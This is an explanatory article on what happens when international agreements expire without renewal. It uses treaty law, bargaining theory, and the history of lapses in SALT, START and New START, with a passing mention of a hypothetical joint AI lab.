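# When a treaty's term runs out and renewal cannot be agreed: New START, the NPT, the International Space Station and a joint AI lab

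## How international agreements end, continue and leave duties behind

New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired on the night of 4–5 February 2026. The two governments had extended it once, in 2021, but had not agreed on a replacement. According to the Associated Press report *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, published in the Los Angeles Times, this left the two countries without binding caps on their arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years. This section describes what generally happens when a treaty's term ends and the parties cannot agree on renewal.

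Some international agreements have a fixed term and end when it runs out unless the parties renew them. Others continue until somebody acts to end them. The difference matters most when the members have fallen out, because those who want to keep a fixed-term agreement must persuade the others to renew it in time, while those who want to end an open-ended one must act themselves. States that set up a joint AI lab, a proposed facility where several states would develop advanced AI together under one agreement, would also have to choose between these two arrangements.

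### Four kinds of duration clause

Treaties normally state how long they last and how they end, as the textbook chapter *Duration and Termination* notes. Most have no end date, according to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of multilateral treaties, so a fixed term is a deliberate choice by the drafters.

The International Coffee Agreement of 2000 had a fixed term with affirmative renewal, which means that a treaty is renewed only if the parties act, by signature, vote or exchange of notes. It would expire on 30 September 2007 unless its Council, where the member governments vote, extended it. An extension needed the support of a majority of the members, together holding two-thirds of the votes. All extensions together could not exceed six years, after which governments that still wanted a coffee agreement would have to negotiate a new one. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 worked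 in much the same way, with extensions of up to two years at a time. Its first term ended on 30 June 2002. The members extended it for one year in June 2002 and for two more in June 2003, each time in the last month of the current term.

Under tacit renewal, a treaty continues automatically unless a party objects or gives notice. Afghanistan and Turkey signed an investment treaty in 2004 with a first term of ten years, starting in July 2005. It would continue after that unless either country gave a year's written notice. When the first term ended in July 2015, the treaty continued indefinitely without a new signature, and either country could still end it with a year's notice.

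The 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines has no fixed term, but it lets states withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify every other party, the depositary (the official who keeps the treaty's records) and the UN Security Council, and must explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the state is at war at that point, it must keep to the ban until the war ends, so a government cannot leave quickly when it would most want mines.

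An agreement of indefinite duration can also include a scheduled review. The Charter of the United Nations has no end date, but under Article 109, if no conference to review the Charter had met before the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, the proposal to call one had to go on that session's agenda. The article does not make the Charter's continuation depend on the decision. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty falls between these types, since its Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide how much longer the treaty would last.

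A good way to compare such clauses is by what happens if neither government acts. If two governments are too hostile to meet, a treaty that needs both their signatures to continue will lapse, but one that continues until a party gives written notice will stay in force until one of them does so.

### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

If an agreement has no rule of its own, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies one. The convention was concluded in 1969, and much of it restates customary law that binds states whether or not they have joined it. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. Even so, the U.S. Senate's file on the original request for ratification, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, already described it as "the authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice".

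Article 54, in the official text from the FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, allows a treaty to end in two ways: under its own provisions, or at any time by consent of all the parties. A lapse, the end of an agreement because its term ran out, is the first kind, and no party has to give notice or a reason. By contrast, a state that wants to end a treaty because of a breach or a fundamental change of circumstances must notify the other parties in writing under Articles 65 and 67, say what it proposes and why, and normally wait at least three months for objections.

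Some treaties have neither an end date nor an exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the party must give twelve months' notice. This rule came up in August 1997, when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, concluded that the drafters had left out an exit clause on purpose and that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. According to the United Nations handbook, fourteen governments sent in their views, and all except Kuwait's stated clearly that the covenant did not permit withdrawal.

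Under Article 70, termination releases the parties from any obligation to perform the treaty further, but it does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that they created by carrying the treaty out while it was in force. Suppose five states run a research station under a treaty that lapses on 31 December. None owes a contribution for the next year, but a member that has not paid for the final year still owes that money, and a member that acquired a share in the building under the treaty keeps it.

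Article 70 does not assign anyone to collect debts or sell buildings after a treaty ends. It applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so careful drafters fill this gap in the treaty itself. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, for example, the Council continues to exist after the agreement ends for as long as it needs to liquidate the organization, settle the accounts and dispose of the assets. If the Council votes to end the agreement, the members' financial obligations also continue until they have paid off the agreement's liabilities.

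### Lapse, withdrawal, suspension and breach

Journalists often confuse these four, and New START is a good case for distinguishing them because three of the four came up in its last years.

Withdrawal by one party ends a treaty that has only two. A treaty with more parties continues among the rest, and under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it normally survives even if its membership falls below the number that first brought it into force. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is an exception, because it would end if withdrawals left fewer than sixteen parties. When a treaty lapses, it ends for every party, including those that wanted to stay.

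Suspension pauses performance of a treaty without ending it. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, the parties must still refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and refused American inspections. The Kremlin stressed that it was not withdrawing and promised to respect the caps on warheads, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Vienna Convention allows suspension only on certain grounds, such as a clause in the treaty, the consent of the other parties or a material breach by one of them.

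A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Vienna Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Under Article 60, a material breach does not end a treaty automatically. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state can invoke the breach as a ground for terminating or suspending it. If there are more parties, all the others must agree before they can terminate the treaty, though a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said New START was being "grossly violated", which alleged a breach. But the treaty ended because its term expired, so nobody had to prove or answer the accusation.

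### Duties that outlive the agreement

Drafters can make duties last much longer after a treaty ends than Article 70 does. A duty that outlasts the agreement that created it is called a surviving obligation. The most disputed example today is in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets foreign energy investors take a host state to international arbitration. Article 47(3) requires a party that withdraws to keep protecting investments already on its territory for 20 years. Investment lawyers often call this a "sunset clause", a term that elsewhere means an expiry date. The European Union gave notice of its withdrawal on 27 June 2024, and Galvao Teles, writing for Portugal as the treaty's depositary, gave 28 June 2025 as the effective date. The law firm Cuatrecasas calculates in *The EU and Euratom withdraw from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024) that existing investments in the EU therefore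 keep their protection until June 2045.

The clause is in dispute among EU members. The Union and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on 18 February 2026, which came into force on 25 June according to the Dutch government's treaty database, *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). The agreement's text is attached to the European Union's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). In it, the signatories take the position that investors from one member state could never use the treaty to bring arbitration against another member state, so the 20-year clause has no legal effect between them. Investors from outside the EU, such as those from Japan or Switzerland, keep their rights.

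A good deal of money is at stake. Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?* counts 162 arbitrations under the treaty by December 2023, about 70 per cent of them within the EU. Arbitrators have not simply accepted the signatories' position. On the day of the signing, a review committee refused to annul an award against Romania in one of the intra-EU cases, according to Mondaq's *LSG Building Solutions v. Romania*. The award stands, but the committee asked only whether the tribunal's reasoning was tenable, so its decision does not settle who is right about the law.

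The argument for a long sunset clause is that an investor who builds a power station needs protection that a change of government cannot remove in a year. Critics object to this same feature. The European Parliament's *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022), a study for its legal affairs committee, accepts that such clauses have numerous benefits but finds that they burden future policymakers disproportionately. Mera Bueno (2026), in *Retirada, supervivencia y cambio climático*, also sees the clause as compromising the freedom of the EU and its members to regulate. If 20 years of protection follow a one-year notice period, the right to withdraw gives a state much less freedom than it appears to. States are still leaving the Energy Charter Treaty despite this. *Finland Proposes Withdrawal From The Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), by the Finnish law firm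 Hannes Snellman, put the membership at 41 states, down from more than 50, and reported that seven of the 41 had already given notice to withdraw.

### Restraining and authorizing agreements

How much a lapse matters depends on what the agreement did. A restraining agreement forbids or limits something, so its lapse frees the parties to act. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Once it lapsed, either government could deploy more without breaking it. Russia said the two sides "are no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV ran as *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*.

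An authorizing agreement permits, funds or runs a joint activity, so the activity stops when the agreement lapses. Under the coffee agreement, for example, members had an organization with a Council, accounts and assets. Once such an agreement ends, the Council's only remaining task is to wind up the organization.

When renewal cannot be agreed, the parties to an arms treaty therefore have more freedom than they had under it, while the members of a joint organization are left with less than they had built. The reversion point is what each party is left with if no new agreement is reached, and it can be better for some parties than for others. For example, a member with its own laboratory can bear the closure of a shared one more easily than a member without one.

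States can keep observing a treaty's limits after it lapses, even though they are no longer legally bound, under a bridging arrangement, which is a temporary and often informal promise to do so. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally responded.

Many agreements both restrict their parties and give them rights. New START capped the two sides' arsenals and gave each the right to inspect the other's nuclear sites and receive data about its forces, which no military grants a rival without an agreement. When the treaty lapsed, the caps and these rights ended together. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and data exchanges had stopped in 2023. Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, still told Bloomberg that "the real loss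 will be a loss of transparency".

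## How an expiry date changes bargaining power

When a treaty comes up for renewal, each government compares the proposed terms with its reversion point, which is what it gets if no deal is reached. The reversion point is no treaty if the term is fixed, and the existing terms if the treaty continues automatically. An expiry date therefore shifts bargaining power from some members to others, even when everyone expects to renew eventually.

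### Fallbacks and the division of gains

States have a bargaining problem when they would all prefer any of several agreements to none but disagree about which is best. The political scientist James Fearon (1998) uses this definition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, taking it from the mathematician John Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash modeled a negotiation by the outcomes that two parties could reach together and the payoff each would get if they failed to agree. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, for example that no other possible outcome would be better for both parties. He proved that only one settlement meets them all, the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

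If the parties can also make side payments, in money or anything else they can divide finely, the product is largest when both gain the same amount. Each party then gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. A party therefore ends up 1 better off if its own fallback improves by 2 or the other party's worsens by 2.

Nash's model has no agenda and no first offer. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal added both in 1978, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official who wants a large budget proposes a single figure, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a reversion budget takes effect. The worse that budget is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to accept.

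To see why, suppose a member government of a joint organization would ideally like a yearly budget of 5, and dislikes other figures in proportion to their distance from 5. If the talks fail, the budget will be 2, which is three away from its ideal. A budget of 8 is also three away, so the member will accept anything up to 8, and a proposer who wants the largest possible budget will ask for 8. If the fallback were 4, the member would accept no more than 6. If the organization would close without a deal, leaving a budget of 0, the member would accept anything up to 10.

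When an arrangement expires without renewal, often nothing is left in place, so whoever controls the renewal proposal has a lot of power. This helps explain why the UN's mandate for cross-border aid to Syria shrank as it came up for renewal, since its supporters feared a complete stop more than a smaller operation. The proposer loses much of this power if the others can amend the proposal or make one of their own.

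### The same agreement with two different defaults

Suppose A and B share a research station. A has no other station, while B could manage with its own. Renewing the agreement is worth 10 to A and 6 to B. Letting it lapse is worth 0 to A and 4 to B.

If the agreement expires unless both sign, A gets 0 and B gets 4 when they fail to agree. Renewal is worth 16 in total and lapse only 4, so a deal adds 12. If they split that gain equally, A ends with 0 + 6 = 6 and B with 4 + 6 = 10. Renewal by itself would give B only 6, so A has to give B another 4, perhaps in cash or in time at the station.

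Now suppose the agreement continues automatically and neither side can leave on its own. The fallbacks are already 10 for A and 6 for B, and a new deal would add nothing, so each side keeps what it has. The station does the same work in both cases, but with an expiry date A gets 4 less and B gets 4 more.

If B's value of lapse rises from 4 to 17, perhaps because B now wants to keep its research to itself, lapse is worth 17 in total and renewal is still worth 16. A would pay up to 10 to keep the station open, but B would need at least 11 to agree to renewal, so under a fixed term the agreement lapses. Under automatic continuation, B must buy A's consent to close the station. Closing it adds 1 to the total, and an equal split of that gain leaves A with 10.5 and B with 6.5.

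| Value of lapse to B | Default | Result | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Expiry | Renewal; A pays B 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Continuation | No change | 10 | 6 |
| 17 | Expiry | Lapse | 0 | 17 |
| 17 | Continuation | Closure by consent; B pays A 10.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

So with side payments, the station closes whenever closure is worth more to the two countries in total, and the default determines only who compensates whom. Without side payments, A would refuse to close the station in the last case, so it would stay open even though the countries would gain overall from closing it.

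The example exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, carrying out the threat to let the agreement lapse in the original case would leave B worse off by 2, because B values renewal at 6 and lapse at 4. If A refused to pay until the last day, B might sign anyway. Second, most agreements with tacit renewal let a party leave by giving notice, as the investment treaty between Afghanistan and Turkey does. B could then end the agreement alone, and automatic continuation would protect A mainly during the notice period. B would still have to act openly and take the blame, which it could avoid under an agreement with an expiry date by letting the deadline pass.

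### Why governments miss deals that would benefit both

Unlike the two sides in the example, real governments do not know all the numbers, and they have reasons to lie about them. If B could persuade A that lapse was worth 9 to B rather than 4, an equal split would give B 12.5 instead of 10. A knows this and discounts what B says. But if lapse really is worth 9 to B, B needs a side payment of at least 3 to renew. If A thinks B is bluffing and offers 2, the agreement lapses, although renewal was worth 16 in total and lapse only 9.

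Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which each side loses something by holding out and hopes that the other will give in first. Each state knows how much it loses without a deal, but knows only the range of the other's possible losses. States that lose less hold out longer, so a state proves that its position is strong by delaying. An expiry date can end this process before either side has proved anything.

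An expiry date sometimes brings agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, Fearon notes, deadlines the negotiators set for themselves had little effect. The key concessions came in May 1967, just before the negotiating authority Congress had given the U.S. president ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let even congressional deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less credible because the law allowed a two-year extension. Treaty drafters therefore face a trade-off, because an easy extension makes an accidental lapse less likely but also gives the parties less reason to settle.

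Some disputes are also over things that are hard to divide. Two countries cannot both host a single headquarters, and if neither can offer the other enough in return, they may end up with none.

Domestic ratification narrows the choice further, because people who did not negotiate the deal must also accept it. By the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had bargained over a complete nuclear test ban for six years. According to Fearon, a limited ban was feasible because it did not need the on-site inspections that U.S. senators demanded for a complete ban and the Soviet Union rejected. Ratification also takes time, so a deal reached in the last week of a treaty's term may come too late.

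A side payment works only if the other party believes it will arrive. If A promises to pay B over ten years, A can stop paying once B has signed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had a similar worry about American assurances that inspectors would not spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese", he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman.

More members mean more possible holdouts, but a holdout has little power if the rest can go on without it. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area. Fearon treats this risk of exclusion as a disadvantage of delay. Holdouts are protected from that risk if a treaty can be renewed only with every member's signature, whereas the coffee agreement allowed its Council to extend the agreement over a minority's objections.

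### The last-period problem

A known end date can also give members a reason to break an agreement before its term ends. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose both states follow a grim-trigger strategy, in which each cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats in every later round. A state that cheats first gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Its choice depends on the continuation weight, δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts today. This weight reflects the state's patience and how likely it thinks another round is. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which matches or exceeds the immediate gain of 2 when δ is at least 0.5. When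 δ is 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 in total and cheating 9, so the state cooperates. When δ is 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the state cheats.

In Fearon's version, how long cheating goes unnoticed also matters. A long delay before the other side can respond has the same effect as impatience, which is one reason arms treaties provide for inspections.

If both states know that round ten is the last, both will cheat in it, because there is no later round in which to punish cheating. Cooperating in round nine then earns nothing in round ten, so both cheat in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so two perfectly calculating states would never cooperate.

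Fearon attaches little importance to this result because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about which round is the last, remove it. The chance of renewal creates that uncertainty. If the weight is 0.8 and a renewed agreement would be permanent, a state that cheats in the last round of the first term gains 2 but gives up future cooperation worth 8 if renewal happens. It therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if the chance of renewal is at least one in four. States also usually keep dealing with each other after a treaty lapses, and they can retaliate then. The problem is most serious when the members have given up on renewal, since they have little reason to maintain a shared building or share their best results in the final year.

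### Fixed terms as insurance

Despite these problems, fixed terms are common. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where member states must register their treaties. Her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. The United Nations handbook's statement that most treaties have no end date may differ because it is about multilateral treaties, while her sample also includes agreements between two states.

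*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models fixed terms as a kind of insurance for states that do not know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. They find out through experience with the agreement and can then renegotiate. Suppose two governments are considering a treaty to share the patents from joint research, and neither can tell whose companies will profit. A cautious government might refuse a permanent treaty that could favour its rival for fifty years, but accept the same terms for ten.

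In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested the argument's predictions on her sample. States should choose a finite duration more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when it is more burdensome. She reports that the predictions "strongly survive" the test. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, she makes the stronger claim that states highly uncertain about the consequences of cooperation often find it too risky to sign without a finite duration. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limited first term gave the non-nuclear states leverage in 1995.

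The full data set has 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos's (2009) working paper, which has the same title as the book, describes how she built the data set. She listed the agreements under subject headings, put them in random order and excluded some kinds, such as those between a state and an international organization. At least two trained coders then answered more than 500 questions about each text. They disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions on average, and she settled the differences with them. Different coders judged which problems the states had been trying to solve, so that nobody could choose a problem to match the clauses they had coded.

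The working paper covers an early set of 145 agreements. Coders found uncertainty about future conditions behind 66 per cent of them, including 80 per cent of the economic agreements but only 48 per cent of the environmental ones. Economic agreements also have end dates more often, as her theory predicts. However, a comparison of two categories is weak evidence by itself, and the 2005 article's statistical analysis is stronger.

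Koremenos concedes that her team had to infer the states' problems partly from the agreements. The sample contains only agreements that came into force, so it cannot show directly how many others failed for lack of an end date. It also leaves out much of the partners' history, which could matter because two governments whose earlier treaties worked well may need less insurance than two with no treaties behind them. Because the coders worked from the texts and counted an extended agreement only once, the figures measure how often states agree to fixed terms but not how often renewal goes badly.

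### Long horizons and harder bargaining

Fearon gives a different reason for short terms. He argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can find it harder to reach an agreement. If a treaty will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a great deal, so a government has good reason to hold out for them. Earlier theorists had argued that a long relationship makes cooperation easier because the threat of retaliation deters more, and Fearon agrees that it makes an agreement easier to enforce.

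In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. Each prefers a different deal, and both lose out each day they go without one. In one of his examples, each state values its preferred deal 20 per cent more than the other, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discount by only 5 per cent, his formula gives an average wait of two years. The states settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will disappear on a fixed date, and they settle faster when that date is closer.

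Fearon's evidence is suggestive. Central banks that want to steady a currency for a short time usually agree quickly, while disputes over borders, which governments expect to settle for good, can last for decades, as the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. But these cases differ in many other ways, and Fearon says he can make only broad comparisons. His result also depends on there being only two possible deals. When the parties can offer any compromise in between, he finds that bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

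An expiry date in a treaty is also a weaker limit than the fixed date in Fearon's model. If governments expect renewal on the same terms, the first bargain sets terms for the long run, and they will fight over it as hard as they would over a longer treaty. If they expect to renegotiate, they can settle the first term faster but will have to bargain again when it ends. By then their fallbacks may differ more than they did at the start. While neither has a station of its own, A and B might agree within a month on ten years at the research station, then spend the tenth year arguing over how much A must pay B to stay.

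## Strategic arms agreements that ran out between 1977 and 2009

Before New START lapsed, Washington and Moscow had passed three end dates for agreements on strategic arms, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's territory. No successor was in force on any of those dates. The two governments filled the gaps with temporary arrangements, which preserved numerical limits fairly well but did not preserve inspections.

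### The SALT I Interim Agreement

In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences and had no end date, and the Interim Agreement, which limited the missiles themselves and had a five-year term. A commentary printed with the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) describes the agreement as "essentially a holding action" to give the negotiators time.

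The agreement froze missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,618, counting those under construction. The ceilings for submarine launchers were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Neither side could inspect the other's bases, so each relied on its own satellites and other "national technical means" to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's.

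Article VIII set a five-year term for the agreement, unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, but included no procedure for an extension. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, declared that the lack of a fuller agreement after five years could give the United States grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. In 1974 the two leaders agreed that the successor should run from October 1977, when the old agreement would end, to the end of 1985. According to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, they saw good prospects of finishing the new agreement in 1975.

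The United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating in August 1977, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Vance (1977) reported in *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House* that both wanted to prolong the Interim Agreement's freeze and agreed that the best way was through "informal parallel statements" or an exchange of letters. On 23 September the United States announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while the talks continued, provided that the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union made almost the same announcement within days. Both sides kept to the freeze after the agreement ended on 3 October.

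Vance's telegram gives no reason for choosing this form, but American law may explain it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act barred the executive from committing the country to limits on its forces except by treaty or with authority from Congress. In 1972 the State Department had therefore recommended sending the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval. A formal extension would probably have needed another vote, which would have been awkward because Congress, when it approved the unequal freeze, had asked that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. A statement of American policy created no commitment for Congress to approve, since the president could change it at any time.

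The two sides had used a similar device in 1972. They promised to observe the agreement from the day they signed it, more than four months before it took effect, unless one of them announced that it would not ratify or approve it.

In 1977 they expected the second gap to be short too. A few days before the freeze expired, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Jimmy Carter that the talks had entered "the home stretch", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) records that Vance told senators on 3 November that the outlines of a new agreement were in sight. Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreement in June 1979, more than twenty months after the freeze expired.

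The parallel statements may have contributed to the delay, because they removed most of the penalty for missing the deadline. The United States did not act on Smith's warning either, and stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. But the statements also protected both countries from the consequences of slow negotiations. The United States observed the Interim Agreement until 1986, well after its binding five-year term had ended.

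### SALT II, a treaty that never took effect

The new treaty, SALT II, would have expired on 31 December 1985, but it never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. This does not require the state to keep every limit in the treaty. Carter and Brezhnev went further and made political commitments to observe SALT II, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes. Ronald Reagan had criticized SALT II, but in 1982 he decided that the United States would not "undercut" it or the expired Interim Agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal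 restraint.

SALT II limited each side to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads, and to 1,200 launchers for such missiles on land and submarines combined. A ceiling of 1,320 covered those launchers plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles.

Both governments adjusted their forces to these numbers. In 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, because a new one would have put it over the limits. Reagan (1986) reported in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that Soviet forces had grown since 1979 from about 600 launchers in the first category and 750 in the second to just below the ceilings. The Soviet Union might have planned to stop there anyway, but its forces would have been unlikely to level off just under two separate limits if it had been ignoring them.

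Informal observance was less successful at producing reductions. Vance told senators in 1977 that the proposed treaty would make the Soviet Union dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers. Around 1986 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* that Moscow was still at least 250 above the treaty's overall ceiling of 2,250. If that count was right, the promise restrained new deployments but did not produce the cut that ratification would have required.

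The number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads also rose, from about 7,000 to more than 9,000. Ratifying SALT II would not have prevented this increase, because the treaty limited launchers.

Nothing changed when SALT II's planned expiry date passed in December 1985. On 27 May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and of encrypting data from missile tests. Moscow maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernization of an older missile. Reagan also argued that SALT II had never been ratified and would have expired by then. The expiry date had no legal effect because the treaty had never entered into force, but it gave him another argument for abandoning the limits. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* confirms that his decision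 ended observance of both SALT II and the Interim Agreement.

Reagan stayed within the limits at first. He retired two more old submarines and said that the United States would remain in "technical" observance until it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. According to an internal account in the State Department's records, his national security adviser expected the compromise to please neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense. *The 131st bomber won't be the most popular aircraft*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, objected that the United States would observe the limits only until they restricted its own plans. That described the 1986 decision fairly, since Reagan said he would have kept the two submarines if refuelling them had been worth the money.

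The bomber landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November 1986 and took the American total above the SALT II limit of 1,320, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported. Reagan had given six months' warning, the same notice the Interim Agreement had required for withdrawal while it was in force, though he no longer had to give any.

All the other NATO members had urged Reagan to reconsider. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the breach a "major mistake" that would make new agreements harder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The two countries still signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991. They also deployed about 1,250 new strategic weapons in 1987, according to figures from the Federation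 of American Scientists. Many of these weapons belonged to programmes that predated the breach, so the figures do not show that it set off a new arms race.

### START I and the gap of 2009 to 2011

START I took effect on 5 December 1994 for fifteen years. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and unlike the SALT agreements, it gave them extensive rights to inspect each other's forces. The parties had to meet at least a year before the end date to consider an extension. They could renew the treaty only by agreement, for five years at a time.

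The treaty had five parties after the Soviet Union broke up: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. They held the meeting required by its renewal clause in Geneva in November 2008, about a year before the treaty was due to expire. In a joint statement published by the news site Scoop, they noted that the treaty obliged them to meet but not to reach a decision, and that they could agree on an extension at any time until it expired.

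In April 2009, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev opened talks on a new treaty instead. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and Russia Regarding Negotiations* (2009), they said that the two countries had reached START's maximum levels "long ago". So neither was waiting for the treaty to end so that it could avoid destroying weapons. They stood to lose the system for checking each other's forces as soon as the treaty ended.

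They had no successor treaty ready by December. On the 4th, the day before the treaty expired, the two presidents promised in the White House's *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (2009) to go on cooperating "in the spirit of the START Treaty", and stated their firm intention to bring a new treaty into force as early as possible. The promise to cooperate was vaguer than the 1977 statements, which had tied each government to the provisions of a particular agreement. The Japan Times' *Expiring nuclear pact to continue* (2009) suggested that it might cover inspections as well as limits on weapons.

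When START ended, inspections stopped, and the American monitors at the missile plant in Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, lost their right to be there and went home. They had worked there since 1988, at first under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and later under START. They watched the plant's gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

Many people expected a brief interruption. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Expiration of START Treaty Expected, No Reason to Panic* (2009) said the expiry should be seen in the context of a "soon-to-be finalized" new agreement. Press reports that month predicted a deal by the end of December, though Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that some lawmakers were upset that the transition would not be seamless. Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The U.S. Senate approved it in December, and it entered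 into force on 5 February 2011, fourteen months after START ended. Inspections resumed that April.

### What the bridging arrangements kept and lost

| Agreement | End date | Substitute | How long it lasted | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 3 October 1977 | Parallel, conditional statements | Until May 1986 | Legal force |
| SALT II | 31 December 1985, but never in force | Political commitments to observe it | From 1980 to November 1986 | Legal force; probably the planned Soviet cuts |
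| START I | 5 December 2009 | Joint pledge to work in its "spirit" | Until February 2011 | Legal force, inspections and treaty data exchanges |

A government can keep to a numerical limit on its own by not building more weapons, but inspections need the other government's active help. The host must admit foreign officers to military sites, protect them legally and agree on what they may examine, and a general promise of restraint does not settle these matters. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) discuss reciprocal unilateral measures and political commitments as ways around a blocked treaty, but they accept that these do not replace treaties.

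The ABM Treaty, which was still in force, also supported the 1977 arrangement. It had its own ban on interfering with satellites and had created the commission in which the two sides discussed compliance, and neither depended on the Interim Agreement. In 2009, Russia and the United States likewise still had to announce missile test launches under a 1988 agreement, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine still had to remain without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But no other agreement gave American monitors the right to stay at Votkinsk.

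Because the limits were not legally binding, each side could also decide for itself when the other's conduct released it from them. Reagan did not have to prove a material breach or follow any procedure before he stopped observing SALT II. Putin's 2025 offer to keep to New START's limits for a year likewise depended on both sides showing restraint.

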